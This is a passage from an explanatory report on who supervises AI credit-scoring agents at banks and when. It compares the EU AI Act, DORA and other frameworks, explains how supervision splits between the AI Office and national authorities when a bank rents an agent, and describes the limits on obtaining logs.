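| AI Act | The bank assesses its own system before launch; normally the national financial supervisor checks afterwards | From 2 December 2027 |
| DORA | The national financial supervisor, or the European Central Bank for the largest banks | Now, with registers collected every year |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody has a duty to check | Whenever a company chooses to use it |
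| Reid and colleagues' controls | Nobody has a duty to check | Whenever a company chooses to use them |

Because the bank assesses its own compliance, no outsider has to examine its logging before the first applicant receives a score. Among the uses listed in Annex III, the Act involves outside assessors only for some biometric systems.

Renting an agent can also bring in a second authority. If the bank rented a ready-made scoring agent that Google had based on its own Gemini model, the AI Office would supervise Google as the provider, while the bank as deployer would remain under national supervision. The two authorities must cooperate, but each would start with only part of the information. The AI Office can order a company it supervises to preserve data, but such an order can't recover data that has already been deleted.

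A supervisory authority can demand the scoring system's logs from the credit bureau, but again only those the bureau controls. A sensible inspection would therefore start with one refused application and ask the bank to produce the record of every step within a week, including steps at other companies.
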